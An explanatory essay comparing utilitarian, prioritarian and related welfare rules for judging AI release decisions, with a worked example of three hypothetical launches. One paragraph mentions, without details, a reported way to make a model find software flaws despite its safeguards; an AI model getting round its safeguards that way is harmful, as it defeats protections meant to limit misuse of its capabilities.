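# Total welfare, priority to the worse off, or enough for everyone: how to judge the impact of deployed AI

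## What has to be decided, and how welfare is counted

AI developers, and sometimes governments, decide whether to release an AI model, to whom, at what price, in which languages and countries, and with what restrictions. These decisions help some people more than others, and they can harm people who never use the model. Judging the overall result requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss or smaller gain. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have proposed several rules for this. Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Prioritarians give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Sufficientarians care most, or only, about everyone reaching an adequate level of well-being. These rules combine people's well-being differently, but applying any of them requires much the same information.

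### Decisions about deployment

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Near the closed end, a few companies hold whatever power the model gives. Outsiders can study and adapt a model released near the open end, but its developer can no longer monitor what they do with it or take it back.

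A model's release alone is little evidence of who gains from it, because most people may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, which depends on money and hardware, on technical usability, and on qualities such as the languages a model handles. In one of its cases, locally running Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta offers for download, took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. A simple chat window, by contrast, opens a model to people with no technical training, including some who will misuse it.

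Developers can also offer the same model to different people on different terms, as the US developer Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the general public got Fable, whose safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. The safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they activated in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept this division and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. The company also cut its price per million tokens (short pieces of text) from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output.

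Prices can differ between countries too. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription to its chatbot, in India at 399 rupees a month, or about $5. The US price was $8, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's best paid plan finally comes to the US* (2026). OpenAI planned to test advertisements in Go and in the free version, and presented them as a way to keep both affordable. Some countries get no service, and people who connect from a place not listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* risk losing their accounts.

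Governments sometimes overrule a developer's choice. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that to comply, the company had to switch the models off for all its customers, including Americans. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained Mythos first. Fable returned worldwide about a week later. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

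### Whose welfare, and compared with what

In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler sets out the parts of a systematic evaluation: a population, a set of possible outcomes, a measure that gives each person a well-being number in each outcome, a rule for ranking the resulting lists of numbers, and a way to handle uncertainty about which outcome will follow. Adler is writing about government policy, but the same framework applies to a company's launch plan.

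A developer's own records cover its customers, so customers are easy to count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, argued for including everyone a system affects. They were concerned about externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. A recommendation system may hold its users' attention while it polarises a country. Automation may lower the wages of workers who have never used the software. Externalities can also be good. A tool for scientific discovery may benefit society far more than it earns its developer. Operators may not know about such effects and have little incentive to look for them, so Korinek and Balwit suggested impact assessments like those that governments require before building a highway or an airport.

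They also showed that the verdict can change with the size of the group being counted. When one company improves its AI system and takes customers from a rival, its workers and shareholders gain. An evaluator who counts the whole country must subtract the rival's losses and add whatever consumers gain from the competition. The June order raises the same issue between countries, since an evaluation limited to the United States would leave out most of the foreigners who lost access.

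The evaluator then has to ask what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic argued this way against the order. As the company understood it, the government's evidence was a way to make Fable find software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to stop that misuse. But Anthropic is an interested party, and its argument covers only the technique it had seen. In the same statement, it concedes that someone will probably find a far broader way around the safeguards eventually. The evaluator has to ask the same question about benefits. A customer who could do the same work with GPT-5.5 lost little when Fable went offline. And if a rival is about to release an equally good model, launching today only brings the benefits a few months sooner.

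Researchers sometimes choose a more artificial baseline because it is easier to calculate with. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, considered a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, *a* and *b*, and compared it with a coin toss. Person *n*'s welfare from the model is

*Uₙ* = the average, over all the choices the model faces, of [*uₙ*(*a*) − *uₙ*(*b*)] × (*p* − ½),

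where *uₙ* is the value that person *n* puts on an option and *p* is the probability that the model picks *a*. Suppose someone values *a* four units above *b*, and the model picks *a* three times in four. That choice contributes 4 × ¼ = 1 to the person's welfare. Someone with the opposite preference gets −1. The authors then add up these figures across people, with a weight for each person.

Hardly anyone's real alternative to a deployed model is a coin toss, so a person whose old model already chose well can score highly on this measure and gain nothing from the new one. The choice of baseline doesn't affect how two models rank by total welfare, because changing it shifts a person's score by the same amount under both. It does matter when a designer limits how much anyone may lose, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do in some of their proposals, because a loss has to be measured against a baseline.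 Someone who wants to favour the worse off needs to know the level from which each gain starts, as well as its size.

### From lives to a single score

A well-being level is a number for how well a person's life goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. Adler applies it to a whole lifetime and lets it depend on income, health, leisure and anything else that makes a life better or worse. Theories of what makes a life better or worse fall into three families. In the first, well-being consists of experiences such as pleasure and pain. In the second, it consists of getting what one prefers. In the third, it consists of goods that are valuable whether or not one enjoys or wants them. The choice of theory can affect how we judge AI. For example, a companion chatbot that a lonely person enjoys and wants may do well under the first two kinds of theory but badly under the third if it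 replaces friendship.

Adler's framework can work with any of these theories, provided the theory allows comparisons between people. He shows why this is needed with an example in which four people have levels 9, 25, 49 and 1 in one outcome and 4, 25, 16 and 36 in another, so the first outcome has the larger sum, 84 against 81. If only comparisons within a single life make sense, the four people's numbers have no common unit, and the evaluator may stretch or shift each person's numbers separately. Adler multiplies the fourth person's numbers by 400 and rescales two of the others by smaller factors. Each person's own levels still compare as they did before, but the sums are now about 647 and 14,639, so the second outcome has the larger sum. Other standard rules fail in the same way, and the only kind that doesn't lets one person's well-being determine the ranking.

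Some economists reject comparisons of welfare between people. Adler answers that such comparisons are a matter of common sense, but grants that the right way to make them is open to ethical dispute. That answer seems strong enough for large differences, such as that between a starving person and a comfortable one, but it helps less with the small differences that a new software product usually makes. Statistical methods can also make these comparisons implicitly. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people choose more consistently when the gap in value between two options is larger. Anyone who estimates values from choices on that assumption will treat a person who wavers as one who cares little, and will give that person's interests less influence on the total.

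With the levels in hand, the evaluator needs a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's well-being levels into one score so that outcomes can be ranked:

*W* = *F*(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*_N),

where *w*₁ is the first person's level and *N* the number of people. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the volume *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the idea to a 1938 article by the economist Abram Bergson. Most such functions respect the Pareto principle: if some people are better off in one outcome than in another and nobody is worse off, the first outcome is better. That principle alone leaves most real choices open, because most of them involve a conflict between people. Going further means choosing *F*, and Adler is explicit that this is an ethical choice.

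Korinek and Balwit caution that social welfare functions, as economists usually build them, count only consequences for individuals and may leave out duties or rights that a society cares about. They also caution that these functions rank every option against every other, whereas real societies agree on only part of such a ranking. People may agree that one launch plan is worse than two others, but not on which of those two is better.

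### Money and well-being

Traditional cost-benefit analysis measures effects in money, by what people would pay for a change or accept as compensation for it. An article in The Regulatory Review contrasts this with a social welfare function, which uses utility numbers that can be compared between people. The two methods can give different answers because an extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, an effect called diminishing marginal utility.

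Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Then $500 does about forty times as much for someone who lives on $1,000 a year as for someone who lives on $50,000. A utilitarian with $500 to give away would give it to the poorer person because it produces more well-being there, even without any special concern for the worse off. Korinek and Balwit describe the special case in which well-being rises in a straight line with consumption. Maximising total welfare would then mean maximising total consumption, and it would make no difference who got the money.

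A choice between equal gains in well-being shows whether someone is a prioritarian. On the same logarithmic assumption, $500 for the poorer person and $25,000 for the richer one are equal gains, since each raises an income by half. A utilitarian is indifferent between them, but a prioritarian prefers the gain to the poorer person. Adler and Norheim take this distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit: utilitarians believe in the diminishing marginal utility of resources, and prioritarians believe in the "diminishing marginal moral importance" of well-being itself. A developer that cuts its subscription price for people on low incomes could therefore have purely utilitarian reasons, or could simply want more customers.

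Well-being also depends on more than income. A rich person in constant pain may be worse off than a healthy person with far less money, so a policy that favours people with low incomes will sometimes miss the people with the lowest well-being.

### Three possible launches

A hypothetical developer can launch a new model in one of three ways. Premium is an expensive and very capable service. Broad costs less and works in more languages. Basic is a free service that runs on cheap phones. The population has three groups of equal size, and everyone within a group has the same level of well-being.

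| | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Premium | 10 | 43 | 92 |
| Broad | 14 | 45 | 83 |
| Basic | 17 | 40 | 81 |

All the numbers are invented. They measure well-being rather than income, so they already account for diminishing marginal utility, and a rise from 10 to 14 benefits a person as much as a rise from 40 to 44. The baseline is no launch, and none of the three plans leaves any group below it. The Pareto principle does not rank the plans, because the worst-off do best under Basic, the middle group under Broad and the best-off under Premium.

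The example leaves out risk and disagreement about what well-being is, since each launch is certain to produce one set of well-being levels on a scale that everyone accepts. It also leaves out people not yet born, since the same people exist whichever launch the developer chooses.

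## The case for maximising total welfare

The utilitarian social welfare function is a plain sum of everyone's well-being levels:

*W* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_N.

With one person from each group, total welfare is 10 + 43 + 92 = 145 under Premium, 142 under Broad and 138 under Basic, against 130 with no launch. The rule favours Premium even though the worst-off group gains nothing from it. Premium gives the person in the best-off group 12 units, as much as Broad gives all three people together, and the middle group's 3 units put it ahead. The rule considers the size of the gains and how many people get them, but not how well off those people already were.

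### Equal weight for equal gains

The classical utilitarians said little about why well-being should be added up. Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each individual and take the balance. But neither he nor John Stuart Mill tried to justify summing in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

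Later utilitarians appealed to equality. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) cites R. M. Hare, who argued that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests. On this view, four units of well-being matter as much in one life as in another, and counting them for less in a rich person's life fails to show that person equal concern. But prioritarians can also claim to treat people equally, because they give the same weight to anyone at a given level of well-being. If two people swapped places, their weights would swap too.

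John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply to a whole society a way of choosing that suits a single person. Someone who puts up with an unpleasant hour at the dentist benefits later, but someone who loses out so that others can gain more gets nothing back. Chappell and Meissner reply that almost everyone accepts some uncompensated losses, including anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need. They also consider the objection that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. In their example, Connie has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They answer that a utilitarian can value each victim separately, feel torn, and regret the death of the one she could not save. That seems right about how Connie should feel, but it doesn't change how utilitarians rank the outcomes.

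### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), derived the sum from assumptions about risk that many people accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate the argument in terms of what is better for people, where Harsanyi wrote of what they prefer. It has three premises:

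- For each person, the ranking of risky prospects from worse to better obeys expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects from worse to better overall obeys it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is the *ex ante* Pareto principle.

Under expected utility theory, each outcome has a utility, and one prospect is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher. The utilities come from comparing outcomes with gambles. Suppose the best outcome for someone is a banana, with a utility of 1, and the worst is a coconut, with a utility of 0. If a strawberry is exactly as good for that person as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.7.

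Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, who both do best with a banana and worst with a coconut. An apple has utility *a* for Ann, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. The overall value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry is *V*(apple, strawberry). Overall value is scaled to be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same even chance of the better fruit in both tosses. By *ex ante* Pareto, the two tosses are equally good overall.
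2. By expected utility theory, the value of each toss is the average of its two outcomes. So ½*V*(apple, strawberry) + 0 = ½*V*(apple, coconut) + ½*V*(coconut, strawberry). Doubling both sides gives *V*(apple, strawberry) = *V*(apple, coconut) + *V*(coconut, strawberry).
3. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a chance *a* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob has a coconut either way, *ex ante* Pareto makes *V*(apple, coconut) equal to *a* × *V*(banana, coconut). By the same reasoning, *V*(coconut, strawberry) equals *s* × *V*(coconut, banana).
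4. The overall value is therefore *a* times one fixed weight plus *s* times another, which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

The argument depends heavily on its first step. In the first toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, whereas in the second, one of them is certain to end up with a coconut while the other does better. Anyone who prefers the first toss for that reason must reject *ex ante* Pareto.

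The three premises allow unequal weights. For example, a rule that counted the best-off group's utility twice would satisfy all three. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure well-being?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but concluded in 1977 that it "does not yield utilitarianism as such" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). The utility numbers in the proof come from gambles, and none of the premises connects them to amounts of well-being. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people at level 5 then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have about 3.2,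 although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Harsanyi's premises all hold, but the resulting rule is prioritarian. Applied to the three launches, it puts Broad first and Premium last.

Weymark (2004), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, makes the related point that overall value is a sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem only because of the numbers Harsanyi chose. Expected utility theory starts from just an order of prospects from worse to better, and any numbers that keep this order represent it equally well. If a theorist replaced every utility number with its cube, the order would be the same, but the overall value would no longer be a sum of the new numbers.

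To turn Harsanyi's sum of utilities into a sum of well-being, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest adding Bernoulli's Hypothesis, on which one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it offers at least as much expected well-being. Utility then rises in a straight line with well-being. The hypothesis implies that a certain life at level 50 is no better for someone than an even chance of 100 or 0, which they grant is hard to believe at first. They defend it indirectly, arguing that Harsanyi's premises, given impartiality, already require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that if there must be a single attitude, neutrality seems privileged because it is symmetric. Neutrality may be privileged, but the premises are equally compatible with everyone being mildly cautious.

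Greaves doubts that there is a gap to fill. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not pick out a single scale for the sizes of gains. Similarly, someone who calls one cube twice as big as another may mean twice the width, face area or volume. So Harsanyi was free to adopt the scale that comes from gambles, and on that scale his conclusion is a form of utilitarianism.

In the table of launches, a rise from 10 to 14 benefits a person as much as a rise from 40 to 44. On Harsanyi's scale, this means that an even chance of 14 or 40 is as good for a person as an even chance of 10 or 44. Someone who thinks the first gamble is better should conclude that the table understates the gain from 10 to 14. Once the figures are corrected, that gain needs no extra weight. Someone who has another way of measuring well-being, as Sen believed he had, will not accept this argument.

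Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen without giving up a separate measure of well-being. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of separately measured well-being. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi's utilities must then increase linearly with well-being, and anyone who accepts the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. However, the extension is possible only if how good a gamble is for a person depends on their expected well-being, which Sen's supporters doubt. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen's critique, not showing that utilitarianism is true.

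Attitudes to risk matter just as much in Harsanyi's other well-known argument, in which a rational and sympathetic observer chooses with an equal chance of being anyone. In the launch example, this observer has a one-in-three chance of being in each group. Expected well-being is 48.3 under Premium, 47.3 under Broad and 46 under Basic, so an observer who cares only about expected well-being chooses Premium. A more cautious one might choose Broad. Rawls used a similar device, but his observer cannot use probabilities and chooses whatever makes the worst position as good as possible, which in this example is Basic.

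If one accepts its premises, the theorem strongly supports adding up some quantity across people. Concluding that this quantity is well-being requires a further assumption about risk or about what well-being is. Many prioritarians instead reject one of the premises, *ex ante* Pareto, and this dispute matters most for risky releases.

### When a sum favours the poor

Utilitarians can reject extra weight for the worse off and still send most help to them, because of diminishing marginal utility. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a utilitarian blogger, suggests in *Egalitarianism Is False* that the same effect explains why prioritarianism appeals to people. On this account, we are so used to diminishing returns from things like bananas, where the first is very good and the fiftieth is worthless, that we may wrongly apply the pattern to well-being itself. This is a reasonable suspicion, since few people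 have a feel for units of well-being as distinct from money or goods. But it shows only that the prioritarian intuition could arise without being true, and the utilitarian intuition that equal gains matter equally is about the same unfamiliar units.

Maximising total welfare can also favour the poor if there are enough of them. If the worst-off group in the launch example were twice as large as each of the others, Broad would produce the largest total gain, with 16 against 15 for both Premium and Basic. If it were three times as large, Basic would produce the largest, with 22 against 20 for Broad and 15 for Premium. A utilitarian developer that counts only its present customers, most of whom can afford to pay, may therefore choose the wrong launch by its own standard.

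Maximising total welfare stops favouring the poor when they gain less from the product or cost more to reach. As Greaves notes, some people get more well-being than others from the same good. A person with a fast computer, a good education and a language that the model handles well may gain more from an hour of access than a much poorer person who has none of these. Adapting a model for a small, isolated community may also cost more per person than improving it for millions of existing users. In such cases a utilitarian chooses the larger total, even if the people who lose out are among the worst off in the world. This is why a utilitarian chooses Premium in the original example.

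### Many small gains against one severe loss

If gains add up, enough small ones can outweigh any single loss, however terrible. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected to this with a case that Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though his injury won't get worse. Rescuing him now means shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think the rescuers should act at once, no matter how many viewers would miss part of the match. Bertram doubted that this conviction is as common as Scanlon supposed.

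Suppose that waiting lowers Jones's well-being by 50 units and that the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.001. A utilitarian will leave Jones where he is if more than 50,000 people are watching. A company that runs a chatbot could face a similar choice if a feature slightly pleases millions of users but leads to severe harm for a few.

Chappell and Meissner report Derek Parfit's alternative explanation that perhaps we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, which is a prioritarian reason. But prioritarians also add up gains and losses, after giving more weight to those of the worse off. If Jones's loss counts a hundred times as much per unit as a viewer's, the tipping point rises from 50,000 viewers to 5 million. With any finite weight, the small losses of enough viewers would outweigh his pain. Anyone who thinks no number of viewers could be enough is objecting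 to both theories, and the objection gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Refusing to add up welfare across people also has implausible implications. One alternative is to help whoever would otherwise be worst off, however many others could be helped instead. Taken literally, this means giving the most miserable person on Earth a lollipop rather than preventing a nuclear war that would begin after that person's death. Another is to satisfy the strongest individual claim. Parfit replied that it would clearly be better to give a million children with cancer five more years of life each than to give one adult fifty more years, even though the adult has the most to gain.

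Parfit also criticised the idea that very small benefits count for nothing against large ones. On this view, we should always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people made this choice once for each member, everyone would gain a year. Choosing the minutes each time would have given everyone about two years, because a year is about half a million minutes. Everyone therefore ends up worse off, even though each choice looked right on its own.

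Chappell and Meissner extend the argument to a single choice. They assume that giving everyone a minute is worth the same the first time as the millionth, so if the minutes are better over the whole series, they are better each time. An opponent can deny this assumption on the grounds that a minute may be worth more as part of two extra years than on its own, because a person can do things in two years that nobody can do in a minute. Chappell and Meissner answer that a minute each for a million people will, on average, allow twice as many finished projects and happy moments as one extra year, since some of those people will be just short of finishing something. They add that our reactions are poor evidence about very large numbers because of scope insensitivity, the tendency to react in much the same way to a million viewers as to a billion.

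Some philosophers hold a middle position called limited aggregation, on which harms add up only against other harms of roughly similar size. Many broken legs might then outweigh one broken back, but no number of interrupted football matches could. *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* raises a difficulty for this view, using the case of a rescuer who is between two of three islands but does not know which two. For each possible pair, limited aggregation can favour the more remote island. The rescuer then seems to have reason to choose the more remote island before learning which it is, even though the people saved will have a longer and more stressful wait.

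### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Maximising total welfare also favours whoever turns resources into well-being most efficiently. Among ordinary people, diminishing marginal utility limits this. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" with no such limit. It always gains more from a resource than anyone else loses by giving it up, so a utilitarian would have to let it take everything.

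Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that future AI systems could come close to this. Such systems might be cheap to run, live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time, or feel pleasures that human brains cannot produce. Shulman and Bostrom call them super-beneficiaries and expect a world full of them to contain much more well-being than the present one. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* treats this prospect as a reason to fear utilitarianism inside AI companies.

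In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) argues that rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the problem. He assumes that the resources for one happy human life could support ten AI systems, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. If replacing humans with such systems one at a time makes the world better at every step, the best world has no humans in it.

Each step is an improvement under most theories that judge outcomes by well-being alone. The ten AI systems that replace each human have a thousand times that human's well-being in total, and average well-being rises too. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of individual well-being counts the human as 1 and each AI system as 10, so the ten together count as 100. The extra weight for the worse off reduces the improvement from a thousandfold to a hundredfold but does not reverse it. Even under a theory that gives no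 weight to well-being above the human maximum, ten lives at that maximum would be better than one.

According to Hong, the main exception is a strong person-affecting view, on which one world can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The new AI systems would not otherwise have existed, so creating them makes nobody better off. The drawback is that this view leaves many populations impossible to compare.

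Hong's argument depends on assumptions that may be false. He assumes that AI systems can have well-being, and in such quantities, though he calls this an open question. He also assumes that sacrificing humanity would be wrong, which a determined utilitarian would dispute. The argument also depends on replacing existing beings with new ones, but Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed population and does not establish that creating new happy beings makes the world better. If a human and an AI system both exist already, and the AI system gets a thousand times as much well-being from each unit of resources, a utilitarian gives everything to the AI system. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of their well-being reserves about 0.1% of the resources for the human, and one who adds up the logarithms divides the resources equally.

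Hong proposes applying this kind of weighting to groups, so that a gain counts for less the more total well-being the recipient's group already has. Under this rule, as AI systems flourish, replacing the remaining humans eventually makes the world worse. But the result depends on who counts as a group, which Hong leaves largely open, and the rule can favour the privileged. In one of his examples, a handful of royals live splendidly while a vast population has lives barely worth living. The poor are so numerous that their group has the larger total well-being, so the rule can rank adding one more royal, with a life that is merely okay, above doubling the well-being of every poor person.

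## The case for giving extra weight to the worse off

A utilitarian chooses Premium because its total is three units higher than Broad's, even though it does nothing for the worst-off group. Many people would accept a smaller total if more of it went to those at the bottom. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes two reasons for this preference. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

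### Priority and equality

Parfit began with a family imagined by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which one child is healthy and the other has a painful disability. If the family moves to a city, the disabled child can get special treatment and will have a welfare level of 10, while the healthy child will be at 20. If they move to a suburb, the healthy child will flourish at 25 and the disabled child will be at 9. The suburb gives the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child and called the move to the city an egalitarian decision.

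Parfit suspected that Nagel would think it just as urgent to help a disabled child who had no healthier sibling. If so, Nagel's concern is how badly off the child is, not the gap between the children. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about changes that reduce inequality without helping anyone. Suppose a developer must launch either Premium or nothing. Premium helps the two better-off groups and leaves the worst-off group where it was. Cancelling it would leave the groups more equal, so an egalitarian has to say that cancelling is better in one respect, even though two groups lose and nobody gains. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. He also argued that if inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement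 in one respect, even if it did nothing for the blind. Prioritarians don't think either change would be better in any respect.

Most egalitarians also care about total well-being, and those whom Parfit called moderates would launch Premium in this case. Parfit (2012) replied that a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is good in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), he thinks the levelling-down objection relies on the principle that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. His counterexample is a woman who can conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different, happy child. Conceiving now seems worse,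 but it is not worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist.

Parfit said the objection had great force but was not decisive. It may matter more for theory than for practice. The encyclopedia entry cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking of outcomes can also be produced by adding up well-being and subtracting some measure of inequality. A prioritarian and a moderate egalitarian can therefore agree about every launch, though for different reasons.

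### From a little priority to absolute priority

The prioritarian social welfare function is a sum, like the utilitarian one, but it first puts each person's well-being through a function *g*:

*W* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*_N).

This function always rises, so every gain counts for something. But it rises less and less steeply, so a gain of a given size counts for less at a higher level. Mathematicians call such a function strictly concave. The standard choice is the Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, gives the formula, in which γ is the priority parameter:

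*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or the natural logarithm of *w* when γ = 1.

At γ = ½ this is twice the square root of well-being. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking, so we can drop the factor of two. Broad then scores √14 + √45 + √83, or about 3.74 + 6.71 + 9.11 = 19.56.

| Rule | Premium | Broad | Basic | Best launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum (γ = 0) | 145 | 142 | 138 | Premium |
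| Square roots (γ = ½) | 19.31 | 19.56 | 19.45 | Broad |
| Logarithms (γ = 1) | 10.59 | 10.86 | 10.92 | Basic |
| Level of the worst-off group only | 10 | 14 | 17 | Basic |

Each row has its own units, so values can be compared only within a row. Premium ranks first until the parameter reaches about 0.25, Broad from there to about 0.73, and Basic above that.

These parameters are easier to judge as weights. A small gain to someone at level *w* gets a weight of 1/*w*^γ, so a gain to a person at 10 counts 8^γ times as much as the same gain to a person at 80. It counts about 1.7 times as much when γ is 0.25, 4.6 times when γ is 0.73 and 8 times when γ is 1. On this formula, a developer should launch Premium if they think a unit for the poorer person is worth one and a half units for the richer one, and Basic if they think it is worth five.

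As the parameter grows, the score depends more and more on the lowest level in the population. In the limit the rule becomes maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off. The best-known relative of maximin is John Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Parfit read this principle as an extreme form of the Priority View. But Rawls meant it for the basic structure of a society, alongside principles of equal liberty and equality of opportunity, so applying it to one company's product extends it beyond its intended use.

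Maximin ranks Premium and no launch equally, because the worst-off group is at 10 either way. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on, so it ranks Premium higher. Parfit found three incompatible answers to this kind of case in Rawls's writing: that the equal outcome is better, that the two are equally good, and that the unequal one is better. He concluded that Rawls really believed the last.

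Leximin faces the same objection as the rule that would hand out a lollipop rather than prevent a nuclear war. In the encyclopedia entry's example, one patient is slightly worse off than a group of others who have a serious chronic illness. Leximin would keep that patient's headaches from getting slightly worse rather than cure the others, however many there are.

### Arguments for the extra weight

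In *Prioritarianism*, Arneson imagines that you can give a bowl of gelato, which will otherwise go to waste, to one of two women. Dolores has been mentally ill since adolescence and homeless for much of her adult life. Felicity has a rich and happy life, a loving family and about a hundred yachts. Felicity would gain three units of well-being from the gelato. Dolores would gain only one, because she has bad teeth and would drop or forget most of it. Felicity's lifetime well-being is 10,000 units and Dolores's is 800, and neither woman deserves her luck. Arneson has a strong intuition that Dolores should get the gelato.

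Dolores gets little out of what she receives, so diminishing marginal utility gives no reason to help her. Her case tests whether we care about the worse off for any other reason. Arneson grants that the intuition that we should help her does not prove prioritarianism, since egalitarians and sufficientarians would help her too. He also distinguishes priority from the idea that preventing harms matters more than providing benefits. A prioritarian choosing between saving Felicity from a broken leg and giving Dolores a great holiday in the Alps would not give the broken leg extra weight just because it is a harm.

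Adler's argument starts from the idea that, between any two outcomes, each person has a claim to the one in which they are better off. Suppose one outcome takes some well-being from Iris, who is better off, and gives the same amount to Juan, who still ends up no better off than Iris was. Their claims concern equal amounts, so if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of a claim at all, it must favour Juan. In the choice between Premium and Broad, the person in the best-off group has a claim to Premium worth 9 units. Someone who would otherwise be at 10 has a claim to Broad worth 4 units, and someone who would otherwise be at 43 has a claim to Broad worth 2 units. A prioritarian can weigh these three claims without also counting the gap between the groups.

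The same thought supports the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer of this kind improves the outcome if it narrows the gap and affects nobody else. For example, it is better for four people to be at 7, 5, 25 and 5 than at 10, 2, 25 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry combines this principle with two others, separability and continuity. Under separability, the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on how well off unaffected people are. Under continuity, a very small change in people's levels of well-being never overturns a judgement that one outcome is better than another. Given the Pareto principle and impartiality, only a prioritarian ranking satisfies all three.

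Adler and Nils Holtug, who wrote the entry, both defend prioritarianism, but the result is mathematical and their critics accept it. Utilitarians instead reject Pigou-Dalton. They can start from the principle that, when two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, we should choose the larger gain, which leads just as surely to utilitarianism. The case for prioritarianism therefore depends mostly on Adler's argument about claims, and a utilitarian will answer that the strength of a claim depends only on how much the person stands to gain.

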